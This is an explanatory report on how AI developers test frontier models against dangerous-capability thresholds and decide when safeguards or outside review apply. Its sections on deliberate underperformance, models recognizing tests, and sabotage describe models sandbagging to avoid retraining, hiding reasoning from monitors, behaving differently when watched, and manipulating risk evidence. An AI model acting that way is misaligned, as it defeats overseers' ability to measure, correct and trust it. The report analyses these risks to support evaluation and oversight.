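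Other human tests have no control group. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts plan attacks with the model's help and rate its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median among biologists was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. When experts disagree this much, the result can depend on which few are chosen.

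The company also tested whether general biologists could match specialists. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These results suggest that the model can make up for much missing expertise, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled trial because no team attempted the task without the model.

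In cybersecurity, the equivalent test may not need human participants, since the threat is often a model acting alone. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether a model can find new flaws in a test environment and build a complete attack without guidance. At OpenAI's Critical level, the alarming result would be a model carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal.

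### Building in a margin

Developers need time to prepare safeguards, so their tests have to identify a model that is nearing a threshold before it crosses. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a buffer for this, measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin between a model that the company cleared and one that would be dangerous. If a developer with such a margin retests every time effective compute quadruples, it will always test again before the margin runs out.

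This works only if the developer can predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its methods "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had not designed its tests in one domain around the buffer and had relied on past observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

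Progress has since been less smooth. Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend line of earlier models, and Anthropic now thinks it was a one-time jump that moved the whole line upward. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its argument that misalignment risk is low. A fixed buffer protects least against this kind of jump.

Developers have replaced the buffer with looser margins. One is an alert level below the main threshold, such as Google's alert thresholds or the scores that Anthropic calls notable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds notes that several companies have tiers that trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable.

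Developers also look for precursors, the simpler abilities a model would need first. Tests that give partial credit help detect these. A model that goes from four signs of progress to ten on ExploitBench is clearly getting closer, though it might score zero both times on a test that counted only complete attacks.

Repeating tests provides another margin, but testing too often can make the tests worse. Anthropic originally retested every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It now publishes test results with each new model, and regular Risk Reports covering all its models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving results an expiry date, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, which may let a model do things months later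 that it couldn't do at launch.

The biggest change is that much of the safety margin now comes from the safeguards. Anthropic protects Mythos 5.1 as if the model had crossed the lower biological threshold, without claiming to be certain that it has. It judges the model to be below the higher threshold but still restricts some advanced biology. This approach is sensible when an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than a missed crossing. It also removes a reason to measure carefully, and Anthropic acknowledges that once the matching safeguards are in place, it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

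### Compared with what?

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so its size depends on which one a developer uses. Anthropic compares models against the world of 2023, while Amazon and Meta compare them against what people can use now. Anthropic's 2025 policy also defined the attacker as someone with money, up to a year of time and no specialized knowledge.

The choice of baseline matters more with every release. In a hypothetical example, each new model helps another 4% of novices complete a dangerous task, and the developer's threshold is an increase of 10 percentage points in the share who succeed.

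| Tools available | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous model | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources of 2023 | 5% | n/a | n/a |
| Model A | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Model B | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Model C | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Model D | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |

Model C crosses the threshold when measured against the fixed baseline, but no model crosses it against the moving baseline, even though four times as many novices can now complete the task. This example illustrates what the Forum calls "risk creep". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, go further and argue that comparing new models with older AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

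A baseline fixed to a past date is awkward to test against because the control group would have to work without tools that everybody now has, and the comparison becomes more artificial each year. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed baseline may be too inflexible in the long run and leaves the question open.

Developers could report both the increase since 2023, which better indicates how dangerous the situation has become, and the increase over current tools, which better indicates whether withholding one model would help. The virology trial of Mythos Preview could support both comparisons, since it included a control group and people using an earlier model.

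### Sources of error

#### Weak elicitation

If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, they will judge it to be further from the threshold than it is. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability.

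Even a modest elicitation failure can undermine a rule-out test. In the earlier example, a dangerous model passed 98% of the time. If poor elicitation lowers that to 80%, with nothing else changed, a model that fails still has a 5% chance of being dangerous, almost ten times the earlier figure. If a missed crossing does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary safeguard, safeguards are justified when the chance of danger is above about 1%. A developer who still assumed the 98% rate would therefore wrongly leave them off.

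Helpful-only versions don't fully solve the problem. The one Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1 still sometimes refused dangerous biology tasks, and the company suspected it was somewhat worse at open-ended science than the final model. Results also depend on the resources a model gets during a test. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure of the RNA task when it had more time, twice as many tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts.

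#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the leading models all score so well that it no longer separates them. By April 2026, models were scoring between 0.79 and 1.00 on the long virology tasks, according to *Section 2*, so whether a model reached the alarm level of 0.80 was no longer very informative.

Small score differences near the top can also come from the testing software. In the latest version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. In the older version, Opus 5 led 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

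Tests of AI research ability are the most saturated. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. This evidence shows more directly than a benchmark how close a model is to the threshold, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

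#### Hands-on skill

Most biology tests involve answering questions, writing plans or analyzing data, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, materials and equipment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not make up for a lack of these, so a high score can overstate the danger. Realistic trials can overstate it too, because the organizers supply the laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

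Tests can also underestimate how close a model is. If experts misidentify the hardest step, a model may fail the test and still help with the step that is actually hardest. Attackers can combine models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, while developers usually test one model at a time.

A test may not accurately measure even a model's skill on paper. SecureBio's DNA synthesis screening test checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order and still assemble into a virus. A model reaches the alarm threshold if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. But Anthropic thinks the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, and it plans to drop the test.

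#### Deliberate underperformance

A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so to avoid restrictions or retraining, or because someone trained it to. Sandbagging is worse than ordinary error because it is most likely to mislead developers when the model is most capable. A developer can check for it by looking for scores that fall below the trend of earlier models, or for a gap between scores on related tests.

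Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These abilities also make the absence of visible sandbagging slightly less reassuring.

#### Models that recognize tests

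A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. This is mainly a problem for tests of behavior, since a model could follow the rules only when it detects a test, but a model could also hide an ability. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of test runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested reportedly rose from 2% to over 20%.

Such figures count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A drop in the figure could therefore mean either that the tests became more convincing or that the model's reasoning became less candid. In its risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes. More realistic tests should help, but they become harder to build as models get better at noticing what is artificial.

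### Probabilities instead of cut-offs

None of these tests gives the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, which is needed to decide on safeguards or outside scrutiny. Jackson and colleagues criticize cyber thresholds for treating a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other, and for using vague words such as "meaningful". Some companies have set more precise thresholds. The startup Magic chose a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI's 2023 trial framework proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity, a threshold the company later removed.

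Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables. Each link records how the state of one variable changes the probabilities for another. Analysts can fill the network with test results, data on real attacks and expert estimates, and update it as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

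A simplified network, with invented numbers, might have three variables. Tests suggest a 70% chance that a model can run convincing phishing campaigns by itself. If it can, there is a 50% chance that criminals will adopt it widely, and otherwise a 10% chance. Wide adoption brings a 20% chance of intolerable losses, compared with 2% without it. The chance of wide adoption is then

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%,

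and the chance of intolerable losses is

0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.02 = 8.8%.

If better tests raise the first figure from 70% to 90%, the chance of intolerable losses rises to 10.3%. A developer with a limit of 10% would have seen the model approach that limit and then cross it. If better email filters then halve the danger from wide adoption, the risk falls to 5.7%, even though the model is as capable as before.

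The network can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's ability from how people use it. If investigators discover that criminals have adopted the model widely, the probability that it has the ability rises from 70% to 92%. Evidence from real use can therefore correct for a test that underestimated the model, but it can't change a fixed benchmark score.

If the estimates in a network are guesses, its result is also a guess, however precise it looks. A developer that wants a low result can adjust several estimates slightly without any of them looking unreasonable. Phishing is also a favorable case because it happens constantly and leaves plenty of data, whereas biological catastrophes are so rare that experts would have to estimate most of the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the method has important limitations, and they do not propose a definitive threshold. Even so,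 an outside reviewer could use the network to see which estimates the conclusion depends on and challenge them directly.

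## How have developers decided that a model has reached a threshold?

Developers rarely announce that a model has crossed an enabling capability threshold. More often, they say they can no longer rule it out, and apply the safeguards as if the model had crossed it. Sometimes they still rule it out, but this has become harder as models have become too capable for the tests.

| Date | Model | Ability in question | Verdict |
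|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping novices make CBRN weapons | Not ruled out, so treated as crossed |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping novices create biological threats | No definitive evidence, but treated as crossed |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Helping with cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached, main threshold not reached |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job | Not crossed, but hard to rule out |
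| September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical cyber abilities | Crossed |
| August to November 2026 | Anthropic's leading models | Replacing its research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Not crossed, though critics disagree |

### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 set the pattern for later ones. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) resembled the current one for helping novices, but covered all CBRN weapons. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even after ordinary improvements in how people use it. If it couldn't, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

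The evidence included an uplift trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored about 63%. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of deployment and security measures. The policy also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4, and Anthropic concluded that it did not. Government testers from the United States and the United Kingdom examined the model before its release, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had the final decision.

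Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run programs on a virtual computer. OpenAI's High threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it classified the agent as High as a precaution. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews such classifications and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. SecureBio tested the agent's biological abilities before its release, and the UK AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards.

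Both companies had been preparing the safeguards for months and could be cautious without stopping a release, so a false alarm would have done them little harm.

Google DeepMind could report that a model was close to a threshold without treating the threshold as crossed. In 2025 it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the Critical Capability Level itself. It thought revisions in the next few months might produce a model that reached that level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Outsiders learn more from this kind of verdict than from "not crossed", and the company has to do less than if it had declared the threshold crossed.

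### Ruling out automated research by survey

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It had planned a rule-out test based on a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, the company had to test for the full threshold.

Most autonomy tests were saturated by the time of Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the published evidence for it inadequate. One of the 16 answers was missing, and Anthropic had counted it as a no.

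One answer in 16 would probably not have changed the verdict. It matters more that the respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging. They also knew the job better than any outsider, and there may have been no better evidence. But a survey is hard to check, and nobody can rerun it.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

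Anthropic responded by publishing a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means that a model misuses its access inside an organization in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting safety research or influencing how the company trains its successors. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. By writing the report, Anthropic did much of this work without having to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

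Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, from October 2025, concluded that the risk was very low. Anthropic called it a "risk report" because it described the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk had met a standard set in advance. The pilot took so long to prepare that it described the situation as of that summer and covered newer models only briefly.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report. METR (2026) thought the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's review appeared on March 12, a month after the report, so the public got an outside view well after Anthropic had made its decision.

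A sabotage report is a sensible response when a threshold is hard to measure, because readers can examine the risk instead of arguing about a definition. But it covers only one consequence of automated research. A model that never misbehaved could still speed up AI progress so much that other dangerous abilities appeared before anyone had prepared for them.

### OpenAI's cyber decisions

OpenAI's cyber classifications went through each stage within a year. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first model with High cyber capability. This was a precaution, as with ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate cyberattacks from end to end.

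In August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and in September it concluded that Astra had. This is the clearest case of a leading developer declaring that a model had crossed a threshold with expensive consequences. It also shows that a developer may have only about a month's warning, which it would lose by waiting for proof before preparing its safeguards.

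### Anthropic's current threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer uses the entry-level researcher as its test. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

Anthropic's first criterion is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to automation. This requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to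 lead to even greater acceleration.

A model could therefore meet the second condition by making people work fast enough, even if it remained worse than them at much of what they do.

#### What doubling means

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power to train its models, and better algorithms make that power 3 times as effective. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

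More generally, if progress is f times as fast as normal, effective compute grows by a factor of 9<sup>f</sup> in a year. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 9<sup>f</sup> ÷ 3, or 3<sup>2f − 1</sup>, which is 2f − 1 years of normal algorithmic progress. If progress is twice as fast as normal, researchers must make three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

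The researchers themselves need to speed up even more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power for experiments. If only labor increases, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. The table applies this model to Anthropic's example.

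| Pace of AI progress (normal = 1) | Growth in effective compute in a year | Growth needed from algorithms | Years of normal algorithmic progress | Increase in research labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | 3× | 1 | None |
| 1.3 | 17× | 5.8× | 1.6 | 2.6× |
| 1.97 | 76× | 25× | 2.9 | 8.6× |
| 2 | 81× | 27× | 3 | 9× |
| 3 | 729× | 243× | 5 | 25× |

Cotra herself estimates that doubling requires a 4- to 9-fold increase. She raises this to about 10-fold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

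The agreement between the two figures is suggestive but not strong evidence. People may be bad at judging how much faster they work, and the model's result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times as much labor if labor had half the weight of experiments, but only about 5 times as much if it had twice the weight.

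This arithmetic explains a correction Anthropic made in April 2026. Readers had noticed that its wording could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and the company confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. In Cotra's model with Anthropic's figures, doubling productivity alone would make algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.2 times as fast.

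#### Just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15. The company stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products, and that the clearest tests no longer showed gains in ability.

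Some measures still separated the models. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2, an internal system, scored 62.8%. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The strongest evidence about this threshold may therefore come from models that are never released to the public.

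Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity professionals, describes the company as noticeably less confident in that rating than before.

Anthropic had been less certain in private. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the version Anthropic gave METR had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

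In Anthropic's own example, 1.97 corresponds to growth of about 76 times a year, and the threshold of 2 corresponds to 81. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Claude Mythos 5.1's score on the company's combined index of benchmarks had a confidence interval more than ten points wide, and estimating the pace of progress requires several such scores. With a central estimate of 1.97, the true value could be on either side of 2, so "not yet" was a more definite answer than the evidence supported.

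In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### The latest verdict

In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong in such a filing, so the phrase is not a forecast. Still, the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed, and "imminently" suggests something close to an expectation.

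On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and again decided that the threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed, but accepted the company's conclusions on biology and misalignment. Cotra had argued a few days earlier that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted evidence.

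Both relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. To avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check these findings properly.

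The disagreement is partly about facts, since the low end of METR's range is far below a doubling. It is also about what the policy means:

- Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities in aggregate. Brinsa describes METR's staff as judging progress on well-specified tasks, which AI may improve at faster than it does at messy ones.
- The policy compares the current pace with progress made without much help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in 2024 and 2025, the true acceleration is greater than a comparison with those years suggests. If an earlier period was faster, it is smaller.
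- The company has to "determine" that the threshold has been met. The policy does not specify how likely a doubling has to be for that.

The last point may be the most important. An estimate of about 2 with a wide range implies a substantial chance, but no certainty, that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The 2025 rule would probably have required the company to act as though it had, because it could not show otherwise, while the current rule allows it to wait before acting.

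### A reworded threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic also changed its higher biological threshold in 2026. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic explains that the model must let a well-resourced team do work that otherwise requires one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold concerns weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

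In August Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help the relevant people but did not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have crossed the old one. Anthropic said the new wording describes the danger better, and that may well be true, since "significantly help" could apply to a good search tool. But when a developer rewords a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the old wording was wrong or merely inconvenient. Anthropic could have made the change more convincing by also publishing its assessment under the old wording.

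In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold, but "with some uncertainty".

In November, Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better than earlier models. As in the previous exercise with a crop disease, teams had 16 hours to work on harmless stand-ins for a dangerous project. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still described its ideas as more novel than they were.

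The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model can't replace a leading specialist. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it. Without that score, each model can be slightly better than the one before and still receive the same verdict.

### How judgment took over

The companies still use numbers when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but the numbers no longer determine the decision. Mowshowitz describes the process as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", although he thinks it usually leads to good decisions.

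This is partly deliberate. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead. It also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. The alternative, keeping fixed scores that models have outgrown, would be worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even for METR, which specializes in measuring them.

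Developers' own staff decide whether a model has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, senior executives decide, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers possible vetoes by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to be among the policy's few meaningful constraints. Outsiders have tested models before release and read private evidence, but in none of these cases did the developer need their agreement.

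AI models have also begun to take part in these assessments. Anthropic's August report included Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may catch mistakes, but Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems capable of automating research might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. Developers should therefore rely less on a model's opinion about whether it has crossed this threshold as it gets closer to doing so.

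Developers have found it easiest to be cautious when safeguards were ready and they could still sell the model. Anthropic and OpenAI readily treated models as past the thresholds for biological help to novices, but Anthropic has interpreted the evidence on automated research more favorably to itself. Its policy pairs the automated research threshold with demanding plans for security research and for monitoring all critical AI development, and crossing the threshold would also have consequences for outside review. OpenAI's judgment on Astra is an important exception to this pattern. There are too few cases to prove that the burden of crossing a threshold explains the difference, and automated research is also harder to define than a cyberattack.

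### Should "cannot rule out" be enough?

The best reason to act on "cannot rule out" is that missing a threshold crossing is much worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. In the earlier example, where it was ten times as bad, safeguards were worthwhile above a 9% chance of a crossing, so a developer that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would act far too late.

When a company has to prove danger before safeguards are required, ambiguous test results favor a release without them. Requiring proof of safety instead makes those results count against such a release, which gives the company a reason to pay for better tests.

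The main weakness of the "cannot rule out" rule is that it may stop distinguishing between models. Once models saturate the tests, a developer can't rule out the threshold for any new model, no matter how much more dangerous it is than the last. The result then depends more on the tests than on the model. A developer with demanding tests may rule out the threshold for a model that another developer has to treat as dangerous, and a third may rule it out using tests that are too hard for any model to pass.

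Unnecessary safeguards also do harm, for example by preventing a model from helping biologists with vaccines. Developers can reduce this harm by placing fewer restrictions on vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for everyone, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

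Treating a model as dangerous as a precaution helps only if the safeguards are running, and it can give people more confidence than those safeguards justify. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, which led it to raise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for that period. The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor chats had taken place without the classifiers.

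These objections are strongest when the safeguards are expensive, so the required probability of a crossing should depend on their cost. Suppose a missed crossing causes a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard's cost counts as a loss only if there was no crossing. A safeguard that costs 1 unit is then worthwhile once the chance of a crossing is above about 1%, while one that costs 50 requires a chance above about 33%. A developer could turn on cheap filters as soon as it can't rule out a crossing, and require more evidence before halting training.

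To be open about how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, a company would have to publish an estimate with a range, not only a verdict. This is possible even for automated research, since Anthropic had a central estimate in August and showed it to METR. Publishing "just below 2, and possibly above" would have shown readers how close the company thought it was and let them decide how much the difference mattered.

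## When do developers' own policies call in outside assessors?

Company policies seldom require outside assessment when a model reaches a threshold. Of the seven developers compared here, only Anthropic defines circumstances in which it promises outside review of its reasoning about risk, and those circumstances are narrow. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models at its High level, but decides for itself whether outsiders should test its safeguards against misuse. The other five decide almost entirely for themselves whether to use outside assessors.

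The table's entry for Anthropic describes version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026. The other entries describe 2025 frameworks, as analyzed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organization SaferAI. Google has since published a new version of its framework and OpenAI has begun revising its own, so their rules may have changed. "Binding" here means only that the company wrote "will" rather than "may".

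| Developer | What triggers outside assessment | Binding? | Who decides | What outsiders examine | Are results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A highly capable model in a significantly redacted Risk Report; a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust; the calendar (about once a year) | Yes | Anthropic on capability; its executives, board or trust on redactions | The Risk Report; in the annual review, compliance with procedure | Anthropic asks reviewers to publish, but reviews requested by the trust can be private |
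| OpenAI | High capability (security audits); OpenAI's own judgment (safeguard tests) | Security audits only | OpenAI | Security and safeguards | OpenAI releases its own account for major deployments |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing fixed | No | Google DeepMind | Plans for safeguards, if consulted | No commitment |
| Microsoft | Nothing fixed | No | Microsoft | Not specified | Microsoft publishes its own evaluations and risk rating |
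| Amazon | None reported | No | Amazon | Not specified | Amazon publishes model documentation |
| Meta | Meta's view that outside experts are relevant | No | Meta | Risk management in general | Meta publishes model documentation |
| xAI | Nothing fixed | No | xAI | Unredacted versions of its publications, if xAI shares them | xAI publishes its own risk information |

Most of these promises leave so much to the developer's discretion that they are impossible to break. OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it thinks a deployment warrants this and if "high quality third-party testing is available". OpenAI judges both conditions, so nobody else could show that it had broken its promise. Meta also leaves itself discretion, consulting external experts "where relevant".

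Such wording can also replace a firmer promise. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August its framework said only that the company "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

Anthropic firmly commits only to letting outsiders read and criticize a report, so it is less of an exception than the table suggests. It promises evaluations of the models themselves by its own staff and by external parties "as appropriate". None of the seven firmly commits to having outsiders measure a model's dangerous abilities as it approaches a threshold, which is when the Frontier Model Forum considers outside help particularly valuable.

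### Anthropic's rule for external review

Anthropic must commission a full external review if a Risk Report meets two conditions at once:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted". The public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for evaluating the overall risk, so its readers can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic.

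Different people judge the two conditions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the employees can make that decision. The redactions count as significant if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust considers them so. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much. Executives therefore can't prevent a finding of heavy redaction by themselves.

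The two conditions give four possible cases.

| Highly capable? | Significantly redacted? | Example | Is a review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A model well below the threshold, with only the names of partner organizations removed | No |
| No | Yes | A model that could replace scarce weapons experts, with the biological evidence withheld for safety | No |
| Yes | No | A model that automates AI research, with nearly all the evidence public | No |
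| Yes | Yes | The same model, with the evidence about the pace of research withheld | Yes |

The likely reason for the redaction condition is that a reviewer with private access adds less when Anthropic publishes its evidence, since any competent critic can then examine it. This assumes that a competent critic will do so, which a formal review would guarantee.

The gap in the second row is bigger because "highly capable" refers only to automated research, so a model can cross either of Anthropic's biological thresholds without triggering a review. Yet companies have the best reasons to withhold evidence from the public when it concerns biology, so readers are least able to judge their conclusions there. If private review is the remedy for necessary secrecy, the biological thresholds need it at least as much as automated research does.

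A summary table in the policy lists external review among Anthropic's plans at the automated research threshold and doesn't mention redactions. But according to a footnote, the table adds nothing to the commitments in other sections, so the redaction condition still applies.

#### Who the reviewers are and what they see

Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with Anthropic's staff.

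The policy also calls for reviewers with reasons to be candid, rather than, for example, teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. An assessor that earns most of its income from AI developers might still qualify. Anthropic selects the reviewers, as the plants in Gujarat selected their auditors, but it must consult its board and get the trust's approval.

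Reviewers see far more of the report than the public does. Anthropic may withhold from them only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so it can't remove a passage merely because it is sensitive. It can split the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. Under the policy, Anthropic promises some time to answer their questions but doesn't promise access to the models.

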